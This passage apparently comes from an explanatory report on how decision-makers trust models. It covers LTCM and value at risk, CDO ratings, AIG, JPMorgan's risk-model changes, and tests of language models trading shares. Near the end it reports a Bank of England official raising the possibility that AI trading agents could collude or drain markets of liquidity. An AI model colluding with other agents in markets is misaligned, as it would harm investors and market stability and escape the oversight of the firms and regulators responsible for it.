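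These differences are shrinking because consultancies now use language models too. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent publications. A corrected version disclosed that a language model had helped to produce the report. As in the BCG experiment, professionals had failed to catch a model's mistakes. The government could at least get money back from Deloitte, which it could hardly have done after asking a chatbot itself. But an outside academic spotted the false references, and he could do so because the report was public. Consultants' reports to company boards are usually confidential, so a board that wants this protection has to check the references itself or pay someone independent to do it.

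## What happened when executives relied on financial models before 1998 and 2008?

Before the crises of 1998 and 2008, the leaders of banks and investment funds relied on mathematical models that reduced a complicated portfolio to one figure for how much it might lose or one grade for how safe it was. Losses in both crises far exceeded what the models had implied. It is less certain that executives' trust in the models caused those losses, because the managers of the fund at the centre of the 1998 crisis understood their models well, and many people who relied on models before 2008 earned more by not questioning them.

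### Value at risk

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on 1% of trading days. It became the most important benchmark for portfolio risk within a few years in the 1990s, according to a Columbia Business School teaching note, *Value at Risk (A)*. The simplest version assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with an average of about zero:

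value at risk = *z* × *σ* × *V*

Here *V* is the portfolio's value and *σ* is its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns). *z* is how many standard deviations below the average return the worst days begin, which is 2.33 for the worst 1%. A $1 billion portfolio with daily volatility of 1% therefore has a value at risk of about $23 million (2.33 × 0.01 × $1 billion). Jorion (2018), in *Risk Management for Alternative Investments*, also covers historical simulation, which applies past price changes to today's portfolio, and Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random price changes.

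Value at risk doesn't measure how large losses could be on the worst 1% of days. Suppose a contract earns $1 million on 99.5% of days and loses $150 million on the rest. Its value at risk at the 1% level is zero, because the large loss comes on fewer than 1% of days. The figure also depends on the historical data used to calculate it. After a few calm years, estimated volatility is low, so traders can take bigger positions without exceeding their limits, and they will still hold those positions when markets become volatile again.

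### Long-Term Capital Management

John Meriwether had led a famous group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. In 1994 he and several colleagues started Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). It was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy and institutional investors. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics.

LTCM specialised in convergence trades. It bought one asset and bet against a similar but more expensive one, expecting the gap between their prices to close. *Arbitrage*, a chapter in the sociologist MacKenzie's 2006 book on financial models, gives the example of Royal Dutch and Shell. The two companies split one oil group's income in a fixed ratio, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. An investor could buy $100 of Shell shares, borrow the equivalent Royal Dutch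 shares and sell them for $108, and make $8 if the gap closed, before financing costs and dividends. A change in the oil price would affect both sides about equally.

Most gaps were much smaller, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make them worthwhile. In one trade it built a $5 billion position with $100–125 million of its own capital and made $35 million, a gain of 0.7% on the position but 28–35% on the capital. Borrowing magnifies losses in the same way. A fund with $25 of assets for every $1 of capital loses all its capital if the assets fall by 4%.

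The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official American account. At the end of 1997 the fund gave $2.7 billion back to its investors, which left it with $4.8 billion in capital, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before.

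On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued its currency. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets, most of which LTCM had bet against. The fund's capital fell from $4.1 billion to $2.3 billion in August, and it lost $550 million of that in one day. The Royal Dutch premium at times exceeded 17%. If Shell's price had not changed, the investor with the $100 position would have lost about $9.

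That investor could still have made a profit by waiting, because the premium disappeared in spring 2001, but LTCM couldn't wait. It had more than $125 billion of assets on $2.3 billion of capital, so its leverage was now above 50 to 1. As its troubles became public, the banks on the other side of its trades demanded more collateral, often valuing its positions as if it had already failed. On 23 September, fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged a deal, but put in no money. The previous owners kept a stake worth about $400 million, a tenth of what they had recently held.

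### Did blind trust in a model ruin LTCM?

In *Value at Risk*, Feridun (2005) attributes the 1998 failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) mainly to its value-at-risk system. Jacobs (1999) describes investors drawn in by "the mystique of mathematics". MacKenzie, who interviewed LTCM's partners and their competitors, rejects the idea that the firm had blind faith in its models.

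LTCM took far more care with its models than most executives take with a chatbot's answer. Its traders had often built the models themselves and knew their weaknesses. Correlations between the fund's positions had been 0.1 or less over five years, but LTCM assumed about 0.3 to be safe. Its risk model predicted annual volatility of 14.5%, while actual volatility before the crisis was 11%. The partners also worked out what would happen in a stock-market crash or an Italian default, and bought protection against a default.

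It still wasn't enough, because the correlations jumped to about 0.7. For 13 positions of equal size and volatility, moving from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the volatility of the whole portfolio by about 43%. That explains only part of the loss. Annual volatility of 14.5% is roughly 4.2% a month, or 6% after the jump in correlations, but LTCM lost 44% of its capital in August, so the individual gaps must also have widened far more than the model allowed. *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) reaches a conclusion these figures support, that the fund severely underestimated its risk by relying on recent history and concentrating its bets.

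MacKenzie attributes the sudden correlation to imitation. LTCM's profits had led other funds and banks to copy its strategy, so many of them held overlapping positions. In July 1998 Salomon's new owner closed the bank's American arbitrage desk and sold its positions quickly, which pushed prices against everyone who held the same positions. After Russia's default, more holders sold, and each sale caused losses that led others to sell. Economically unrelated trades lost money together because the same investors held them. Something similar happened in August 2007 to share-trading funds that relied on computer models.

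Traders could copy Meriwether's group without sharing its model. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, told MacKenzie that less sophisticated traders watched what the group bought and then adjusted their own models to justify the same purchases.

A general rush to safety could also explain many of the price movements, so MacKenzie looked for cases where imitation would have moved prices differently. He compared the volatility implied by the prices of five-year options on six stock-market indices. It rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points for the five indices on which LTCM had sold these options, but by only 4.7 in Japan, where it had not. The gap between the fixed rate on swaps (contracts to exchange interest payments) and government bond yields widened by 0.23 percentage points in the United States and 0.40 in Britain, where LTCM had bet that it would narrow.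 It widened by only 0.06 in France, where LTCM had bet that it would widen. Data were available for nine of the fund's 13 major positions, and all nine moved in a way that fits the imitation theory.

This evidence calls for caution because the price data came from the partners' next fund, and the partners had an interest in blaming other people's selling. But Costas Kaplanis, who ran arbitrage at Salomon, gave much the same account, and outsiders could check the price differences between countries. So imitation probably made the losses much worse.

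The President's Working Group treats excessive leverage as the main policy issue. MacKenzie answers that LTCM's leverage of about 27 to 1 in early 1998 matched the average of the five biggest investment banks at the end of that year. That comparison understates LTCM's risk, because those banks had other income and sources of cash, and the Working Group considered it likely that LTCM's exposure to certain market risks was several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio.

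LTCM's decision to return $2.7 billion also mattered a great deal. If it had kept that money and made the same trades, it would have had about $5 billion of capital at the end of August, and its leverage would have been about 25 to 1 instead of more than 50 to 1. The partners returned the money as a choice about how to share profits. Their models didn't require it, though their risk estimates probably made it feel safe.

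*Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that weak credit checks by banks and brokers had allowed the fund to become too large and too indebted. The banks were competing for hedge funds' business and had relaxed their terms.

Risk limits may have made the selling worse. When a trading desk reaches its value-at-risk limit, it has to cut its positions, even if it expects prices to recover. If many banks have similar limits, they may all sell into the same falling market. MacKenzie thinks this may have contributed to the 1998 crisis, which came soon after regulators began to let banks use their own value-at-risk models to set part of their required capital. In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, Jorion defends these models against the backlash after the crisis. MacKenzie notes that Jorion disputes the claim about risk limits.

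### How risky mortgages became triple-A securities

Before 2008, banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided the claims into layers called tranches. Suppose a $100 million pool has a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a top tranche of $80 million. If borrowers' defaults cost the pool $12 million, the bottom tranche loses all $5 million, the middle tranche loses $7 million and the top tranche loses nothing.

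Banks had trouble selling the lower tranches. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official American report on the 2008 crisis, describes their solution. They bought BBB-rated tranches from many pools and combined them into a new security, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). BBB was close to the lowest rating that cautious investors would accept. The banks then divided the CDO into tranches too, and rating agencies gave most of these new tranches their highest grade, triple-A.

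The rating agencies believed that if one BBB security failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time. This was plausible for loans to unrelated companies but much less so for BBB mortgage tranches. Each tranche depended on thousands of mortgages, so a few defaults couldn't ruin it, but a nationwide fall in house prices could ruin it and many of the other BBB tranches in the CDO.

### What the Gaussian copula assumed

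Banks and rating agencies commonly estimated this risk with a Gaussian copula, a formula that combines separate default risks into one picture of how often defaults happen together. In its simplest version, each bond *i* gets a hidden score:

*X*<sub>i</sub> = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Z*<sub>i</sub>

*M* stands for conditions that affect every bond, such as house prices, and *Z*<sub>i</sub> for chance events that affect only that bond. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bond defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which is −1.645 for a bond with a 5% chance of default. The important assumption is the correlation *ρ*. If it is 0, the bonds default independently, and if it is 1, either all of them default or none do.

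Now take a very large pool in which each bond has a default probability *p* and pays nothing if it defaults. The top tranche loses money only if more than a share *a* of the bonds default. The chance of this is

Φ( [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − √(1 − *ρ*) × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*a*)] / √*ρ* )

where Φ gives the probability that a normal variable falls below a given value and Φ<sup>−1</sup> reverses the calculation. With *p* at 5% and *a* at 20%, the results are as follows.

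| Correlation *ρ* | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 0.37% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% |

Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.10 makes a loss on the top tranche about 30 times as likely, even though the expected loss on the whole pool is 5% in every row. A higher correlation makes defaults more likely to happen together, which moves risk from the bottom tranche to the top one. An executive who asked only how many mortgages were likely to default would have missed this.

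Nobody can observe the correlation between defaults directly, and joint defaults are rare while house prices are rising, so there is little data for estimating it. The normal distribution adds to the problem because it makes joint extreme events rare unless the correlation is very high.

But the Gaussian copula does not deserve all the blame, because the default probabilities were a weak input as well as the correlation. Even a perfect formula for combining defaults would not have helped a bank that misjudged the borrowers. If the true default probability were 20% instead of 5%, the chance of a loss on the top tranche would be about 45% even with a correlation of 0.10.

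### What UBS's leaders asked

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down the value of its American mortgage investments by $18.7 billion in 2007 and another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. In a report to shareholders, the bank blamed inattention, overconfidence and poor risk procedures. People inside UBS had raised concerns about the performance of its in-house hedge fund within six months of the fund's launch in June 2006, but the bank did not close it until May 2007.

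Part of the exposure began as a precaution. Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* quotes the shareholder report on a decision from late 2002 or early 2003. UBS's credit department had lowered its internal rating for Japan, so the team that managed the bank's emergency cash reserve had to sell many of its Japanese government bonds, and it bought American asset-backed securities instead. The ratings rule worked as UBS intended, but it moved part of the bank's safest money into the market that later collapsed.

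The Recapitulator (2008), a blogger who read the report, says that unnamed external consultants also advised UBS to expand into a trade the blogger calls already crowded. If so, UBS's losses had some of the same causes as copying among management consultancies' clients.

UBS's account suggests more that its leaders asked too few questions than that they studied the models and misread them. But the account is not neutral, because the directors who published it had reason to prefer a version that didn't blame them. *UBS Raps Banker for Woes* (Bart, 2008) reports that the bank published details under pressure from shareholders and laid much of the blame on Huw Jenkins, who had already left as head of its investment bank.

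### What AIG's model left out

AIG, an American insurer, sold credit default swaps on the top tranches of CDOs. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the losses if the security defaults. AIG set up the swaps so that its model showed a 99.85% chance of no losses, even in a recession as bad as the worst since the Second World War. The swaps resembled the contract that pays a little almost every day and has a value at risk of zero.

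By 2005, some AIG executives were growing worried about how many subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit, stood behind the credit default swaps sold by the company's AIG Financial Products unit. The unit still sold another $36 billion of swaps that year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), which summarises the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's findings. The unit completed 37 deals between September 2005 and July 2006, including one on a collateralised debt obligation backed 93% by subprime assets. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, told the Commission that in February 2006 he "remained confident in our risk analysis for the existing deals", according to Insurance Times' *Ex-AIG FP boss would have got taxpayer a better deal*.

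Cassano also argued that AIG would have suffered few if any actual losses on the swaps if nobody had unwound them during the rescue. Even if he was right, AIG would still have needed the rescue, because the contracts required it to hand over collateral when the market value of the securities fell, whether or not anyone had defaulted. Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion in July 2007. By September 2008 AIG could not meet the collateral demands, and the Federal Reserve rescued it in return for a stake of about 80% for taxpayers. Losses in a separate business that lent out AIG's securities added to the pressure.

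The model therefore assessed the risk of defaults, while the company ran out of cash. Robert Lewis, AIG's chief risk officer, told the Commission that what happened "was beyond anything we had planned for", according to Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano, Goldman’s Lewis* (2010). By contrast, Goldman's president, Gary Cohn, testified that the bank had spent considerable shareholder money on insurance against AIG failing to pay.

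### Deference or incentives?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that human action and inaction caused the crisis, not "computer models gone haywire". Its interviews support this. Banks, rating agencies and the managers who chose a CDO's assets earned fees for each deal, and most fees rose with the amount sold. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said it wasn't his job to decide whether the rating agencies' models made the right assumptions. Chris Ricciardi, who had run Merrill Lynch's CDO desk, said he did not track how the securities performed after the sale.

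Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG all kept exposure to the top tranches. Fees alone don't explain why they kept so much of the risk, since a bank that knew these tranches were dangerous should have sold them. The Commission's explanation is that the companies "had believed their own models". Wing Chau, whose firms managed CDOs, said the stable ratings had lulled him and many investors.

This evidence for deference is weaker than it looks, because a company and its employees can have different interests. A banker whose bonus depended on completing a deal would be happy for the bank to keep the tranches that nobody wanted to buy. Their triple-A rating made this easy, since companies could hold them with little or no capital behind them. The banker might have believed the rating, or might have had no reason to question it openly.

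Before the 2008 crisis, incentives most likely discouraged people from checking the risks, and they could cite the models as a respectable reason not to. Some AIG executives did worry, and they needed no new mathematics to do so. Blind deference to models and the pursuit of quick bonuses explain little of LTCM's failure in 1998, because its partners knew the models and lost most of their own stake. Debt, overlapping positions and too little historical data explain more.

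### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives held by its chief investment office in London. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who had built the position, the "London Whale" because his trades were large enough to move prices. In January his unit was exceeding its value-at-risk limit. The bank then introduced a new model that roughly halved the unit's reported value-at-risk, which put it back within the limit even though it hadn't sold anything.

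JPMorgan soon abandoned that model. When it changed the formula again in early 2013, the portfolio was on at least its fourth value-at-risk model since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. The bank said this last change made its methods consistent and had an insignificant effect. Banks sometimes need to replace their models, but a new model that lowers a trader's reported risk just after a breach is suspicious and deserves much more scrutiny than one that raises it.

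A small change in definition can make the same portfolio look less risky. In the $1 billion example, reporting the loss that the portfolio should exceed on 5% of days instead of 1% lowers the figure from $23 million to about $16 million. People who want to keep a position can go on changing the model until it supports them, as Roll's mortgage traders did, and they are not deferring to the model when they do this.

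### From risk figures to written advice

Executives can treat a language model the same way, and far more easily. JPMorgan needed staff to build and approve a new formula, and it had to disclose its value at risk to investors, so outsiders could notice the changes. A chief executive who dislikes a chatbot's answer can rephrase the question in seconds and show the board only the last version. At Krafton, ChatGPT first gave Changhan Kim an answer he didn't want.

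AIG's mistake could also happen with written advice. A model may correctly predict that an acquisition will pay for itself over ten years, but the company may run short of cash in the second year. Directors can ask what would make the company fail even if the advice were right. Many directors could have asked this about AIG's swaps without understanding the mathematics, though they would have needed to know about the collateral terms.

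Written advice is in one respect easier to question than a bare number, because it gives reasons in ordinary language. A director who has never heard of a copula can still ask why house prices in Florida and California would not fall together. But reasons can also persuade people who would have distrusted the number alone, and the BCG experiment showed that a wrong recommendation can be well written.

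Executives can check a value-at-risk model against actual losses within a year, but they can't check strategic advice that quickly. Losses should exceed a 1% value at risk on about two or three of 250 trading days, so if they exceed it on ten, something is wrong with the model. A company that makes two acquisitions a year has too few results for such a test. LTCM could also adjust its model by raising the correlations, whereas a director who suspects that a chatbot's advice is too optimistic has no equivalent number to change unless they ask for the forecasts behind the recommendation and test them separately.

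Crowding also works differently outside financial markets. LTCM's imitators hurt it most when they sold, because their sales lowered the value of what it still held and lenders demanded cash the same day. If several hospital-equipment makers follow the same advice into one market and some later leave, the ones that stay gain customers. Losses in a crowded product market also build up over years, which gives a company without heavy debts time to change course. A company that borrowed to buy a rival has less time, especially if its competitors are trying to sell similar businesses at the same time.

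## What happens when investment decisions are handed to algorithms?

The traders who copied LTCM still had to decide when to sell. Some investors now leave that decision to software. Market prices change all day, so the results are easier to measure than those of a corporate strategy. So far, most language models that traded alone have lost money or done no better than the market, and some of the successes came from rising prices or from models trained on text about the period they were tested on.

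### How much a firm can delegate

When a firm delegates least, its software only suggests trades, and a portfolio manager accepts or rejects each one. VITAL, the program that a Hong Kong fund said had joined its board, worked roughly like this. A firm delegates more when it lets software trade within limits, such as a maximum loss per day. No one approves individual trades, but a risk manager can stop the program, and separate controls can block orders that break a limit. With full delegation, the software chooses the whole portfolio. Managers can still switch it off and investors can withdraw their money, but both usually see the trades only afterwards.

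In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of AI use in UK financial services. Among firms that answered in full, 80% used AI agents to support decisions that people controlled, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). On a separate question about autonomy, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to execute trades or take similarly important steps, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 105 firms gave full answers, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that they don't represent the whole sector.

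### From data to positions

Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma are among the best-known systematic funds, in which researchers develop trading rules and computers apply them. Such firms guard their rules closely, but the general method is no secret. Researchers collect prices, company accounts and other data, look for a pattern that predicts returns, and test it on data they did not use to find it. If the pattern survives trading costs, software turns the forecasts into positions. For shares that move independently, a simple rule is

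*w* = *μ* / (*λσ*²)

where *w* is the share of the fund's capital in a stock, *μ* is its forecast return above the interest on cash, *σ* is its volatility and *λ* is the fund's aversion to risk. If two shares have the same forecast but one is twice as volatile, the fund puts a quarter as much into it.

The forecasts need to be only slightly better than chance. A fund that is right on 51% of 10,000 independent, equal-sized bets can expect 5,100 wins. Coin-tossing would give 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the fund's edge would begin to be distinguishable from luck. Real bets overlap, which makes the evidence weaker.

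In July 2024 Bridgewater, a large American hedge-fund firm, launched a fund of about $2 billion that relies on machine learning to make decisions. Bridgewater says its AIA Labs division combines its own system for learning from tables of data with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. The firm also says in *AIA Labs* that its systems explain their logic so that people can question it, and that they now manage billions of dollars. Greg Jensen, who leads the work, was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, Fortune (2024) reports, so he has a personal interest in the technology's success.

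Nir Bar Dea, Bridgewater's chief executive, said in 2025 that the firm's AIA Labs fund had performed on par with human-led strategies, but he gave no figure, according to GMT8 Press. An account of 2025 returns copied on Longterm Wiki gives 11% for the AIA Labs fund and 34% for the firm's flagship, Pure Alpha II. If these figures are right, the AI fund returned about a third as much as the flagship. One year of returns isn't enough to show which method is better, especially if the two funds took different amounts of risk.

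### Funds sold as AI-managed

Earlier AI funds did little to justify their marketing. AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund that used IBM's Watson to choose American shares, started in October 2017. By the end of 2024 it had returned far less than a fund that tracked the S&P 500. Sentient Investment Management, a hedge fund that developed trading strategies with evolutionary algorithms, closed in 2018 after about two years.

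An index of AI hedge funds can hide failures like Sentient's if it leaves out funds that have closed. Suppose 100 funds return 5% on average, but 20 of them lose 10% and close. The 80 survivors returned 8.75% on average, so an index of survivors would overstate the average return by almost four percentage points. This survivorship bias also affects tests on past prices. Wang (2026) calculates in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that an equal investment in 56 of today's largest American companies would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 fund, but investors in January 2020 could not have known which companies would be on that list.

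Small investors also follow AI-based portfolios online, and these can close suddenly. The Claude Portfolio, which the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez-Lira ran independently of Anthropic, gained about 19% between March and early August 2026, while the S&P 500 gained 12.2%. Followers had put $27 million into it, according to Globes' *הוא השקיע עם קלוד, עקף את S&P 500, סחף עשרות מיליונים*. Days later the account shut without explanation. His DeepSeek-based portfolio continued, having gained 74% over 12 months. An investment manager told Globes that Claude only suggested ideas for the first portfolio, and that Lopez-Lira checked them and made the trades himself. Its return therefore also depended on his judgement.

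### Models that trade without a person

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the technology company Nof1, eight leading AI models traded American technology shares for two weeks with no person making the decisions. Each model received $10,000 in each of four competitions. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the combined portfolio lost about a third of its money, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said that language models "can't really make money by themselves" without elaborate software and data around them. Nof1 sells a system for building trading agents, so he has a commercial reason to say this.

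Grok 4.20 did much better than the other models, making money in all four competitions and gaining 12% on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models made a profit in only two of their 28 results. If every result had the same independent 6-in-32 chance of a profit, the probability that at least one of the eight models would make money in all four competitions would be about 1%. But the competitions covered the same market over the same fortnight, so one lucky approach could be profitable in all of them. ForkLog also reports that an earlier Grok model finished the previous season with only $4,208 of its $10,000.

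Results from other trials are similarly scattered. The University of Hong Kong had ten models trade currencies, metals and an American share index for six weeks from April 2026. It gave each model $100,000 but did not say whether the money was real. Alibaba's Qwen gained nearly 10% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). A blog that tracked 11 trading contests found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two, ThinkAdvisor reports.

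In live tests on shares and cryptocurrencies, *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that the design of the trading agent, the software built around the language model, affected results more than the choice of model. A contest between named models may therefore be weak evidence of which one gives the best investment advice.

### Separating skill from luck and memory

A rising market can make any investor look skilled. Analysts separate skill from market movements by estimating an equation such as

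*R* = *α* + *β*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1</sub> + … + *β*<sub>4</sub>*F*<sub>4</sub> + *e*

*R* is the portfolio's return above the interest on cash. Each *F* is the return on a common bet, such as the whole market or fast-growing companies, and each *β* measures how heavily the portfolio makes that bet. *α*, or alpha, is the average return left over, and *e* is noise. If the market beats cash by 10 percentage points, a portfolio with a market *β* of 0.8 should beat cash by 8 points without any skill. If it beat cash by 9 points, its alpha would be one percentage point.

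Wang tested six models on three periods of the American stock market, in 91 runs. None of the runs had a statistically significant alpha, and in the median run 78% of the return came from common bets. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets a model's random choices, shifted a model's return by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points, so a ranking based on one run each would have been unreliable.

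Tests on past data also go wrong when the software uses information that was not yet available. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when he let it trade only after each headline appeared. The profit had come from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first test had treated as available in time to trade at the closing price.

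Language models may also have memorised what happened during the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. The correlation between its ranking and the real one was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Researchers can hide company names and dates, but a model may still recognise a famous crash from its pattern. This is a reason to be cautious about a JPMorgan test in which the best AI agent beat a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year over two decades. *AI基金经理更厉害？* (李, 2026) reports that the bank warned that the result came from historical simulation and that nobody had tested the agent in live trading.

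Most of Wang's models were small or mid-sized, so stronger ones might do better. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, on Chinese shares. Each model wrote a strategy using results from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then tried it on 2024. Astra scored highest, but none of the nine beat an equal investment in every share. Any memory of 2024 from their training should have helped the models, which makes the result more discouraging. High returns can also mislead. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports a separate test of ten models on Chinese shares, with the companies' identities hidden. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% while the index gained 36.9%, but almost none of the ten models showed any skill at picking shares.

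### August 2007

Quantitative funds can be profitable for years and still lose heavily if too many of them own the same shares. In 2007, many funds bought shares their models rated as cheap or promising and sold short those that looked expensive, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A fall in the market would hurt the first group of shares and help the second. But according to LeCompte, in *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, returns on these strategies had shrunk since 1995 as more money came in, and by 2007 a fund needed 4.5 times as much leverage to maintain its returns.

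In the week of 6 August, several of these funds lost money at the same time. Press reports said some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so his description more likely reflects a flawed model than bad luck.

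In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated portfolios based on five common ways to value shares because they could not see the quantitative funds' holdings. If real funds were selling similar portfolios, the simulated ones should lose money too. The results suggest that funds began closing positions in July 2007. Trading records point to a short burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one that ended at 1 p.m. on 6 August.

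The likely mechanism was a chain of forced trades like the one that hit LTCM. Funds that needed cash sold the shares they owned and bought back the ones they had sold short, which pushed prices against every fund with the same positions. Market makers, who normally buy when others are in a hurry to sell, were losing money too, and some of them pulled back from 8 August. Khandani and Lo explain that prices partly recovered on 10 August, but funds that had cut their positions missed some of the rebound. Their account is partly conjecture, because nobody has published the funds' trades, but it explains both the losses and the sudden reversal well.

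People can cause the same kind of crowding without any algorithm. In July 2026, the assets of Situational Awareness, a fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälytyökalut ovat piensijoittajan ulottuvilla* (2026). The fund had borrowed to buy AI infrastructure companies and had bet against software companies as protection, and both bets lost at once. When its brokers demanded more collateral, it had to sell shares below market prices. Salkunrakentaja attributes the losses to leverage and concentration, not a trading error by an AI system. According to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, the Bank said that investors closing stretched positions had amplified July's fall in AI shares.

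### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A software error nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, an American broker. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 small customer orders, its system for sending orders to stock exchanges made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, according to the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight lost over $460 million.

During an update, a technician failed to install new code on one of eight servers, which still contained an old function that Knight no longer used. The new type of order activated that function, and a defect stopped it from registering that orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

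Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them, the SEC found. The emails were not designed as alerts, so this was partly a design failure. Knight also had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Trading could continue after the firm passed its own limits. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the error cost it.

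Knight's software executed bad instructions and made no judgement about markets. A language model that trades could also place far too many orders because of a simple fault in the software around it. Automatic limits can contain such a fault even before anyone understands it.

### What regulators say about herding

Regulators are more concerned about many firms' software acting together than about one firm's error. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents could make markets more volatile if they responded to similar information, even if each agent worked as intended, Business Quarter reports. The committee considers these agents' use in the most important financial functions to be limited for now. Committee member Jonathan Hall also raised the possibility that they could collude or leave markets short of buyers and sellers, according to *Bank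 of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

The evidence for herding is mixed. In Alpha Arena, Claude and Gemini had the same instructions, but Claude mostly bet on rising prices while Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones. Such differences would make herding less likely. But in Wang's experiment, all five models that traded more than a few times favoured shares with the most positive news. Klement reports in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* that when Andrew Lo and colleagues gave seven models 64 situations involving a share, the more capable models gave more similar valuations. Better models could therefore make herding worse. Agents that usually disagree could also sell together in a crisis, which a short contest would probably not reveal.

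The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is testing language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market through Project Logos, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS (2026) says that shared AI infrastructure could make decisions more alike. Many firms already rely on the same suppliers. The three largest sellers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships in the British survey, Lewis Silkin reports.

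Regulators have not settled on a remedy. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules between countries, has set out 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including management oversight, testing and incident management. These should help a firm avoid Knight's mistakes, but even a well-run firm can hold the same shares as everyone else. The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2024 that AI-driven trading could make markets more efficient but also more volatile under stress, and suggested that exchanges review the rules that halt trading after sharp price moves. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic".

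### What trading results can tell a board

The models' failure to beat the market is weak evidence that they would be bad at corporate strategy. Share prices already reflect most public news, so a model that understands a headline perfectly may still make no money from it. By contrast, a hospital-equipment maker knows things about its customers that its rivals don't, and it can influence whether its plan works. A model might therefore help it choose a strategy and still be a bad trader. A model that trades well might also be bad at strategy, because its trading record shows only that it can predict prices.

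Trading gives faster feedback than corporate strategy, but mainly about faults. A firm can discover within minutes that its trading software is broken, but may need years to learn whether its trading strategy is any good. Suppose a fund beats its benchmark by an average of two percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of four points. The average gain would take about (2 × 4 / 2)² = 16 years to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. Directors should therefore give little weight to one good year of trading by an AI vendor.

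Language models seem more useful when people give them an explicit rule. Wang told agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of their money in cash when markets looked uncertain. In all six comparisons the agents held less in shares, by 30 percentage points on average, and their largest losses shrank by 9.4 points. A board could give a model firm limits on debt or the price of a deal, though it would still need a separate check to enforce them.

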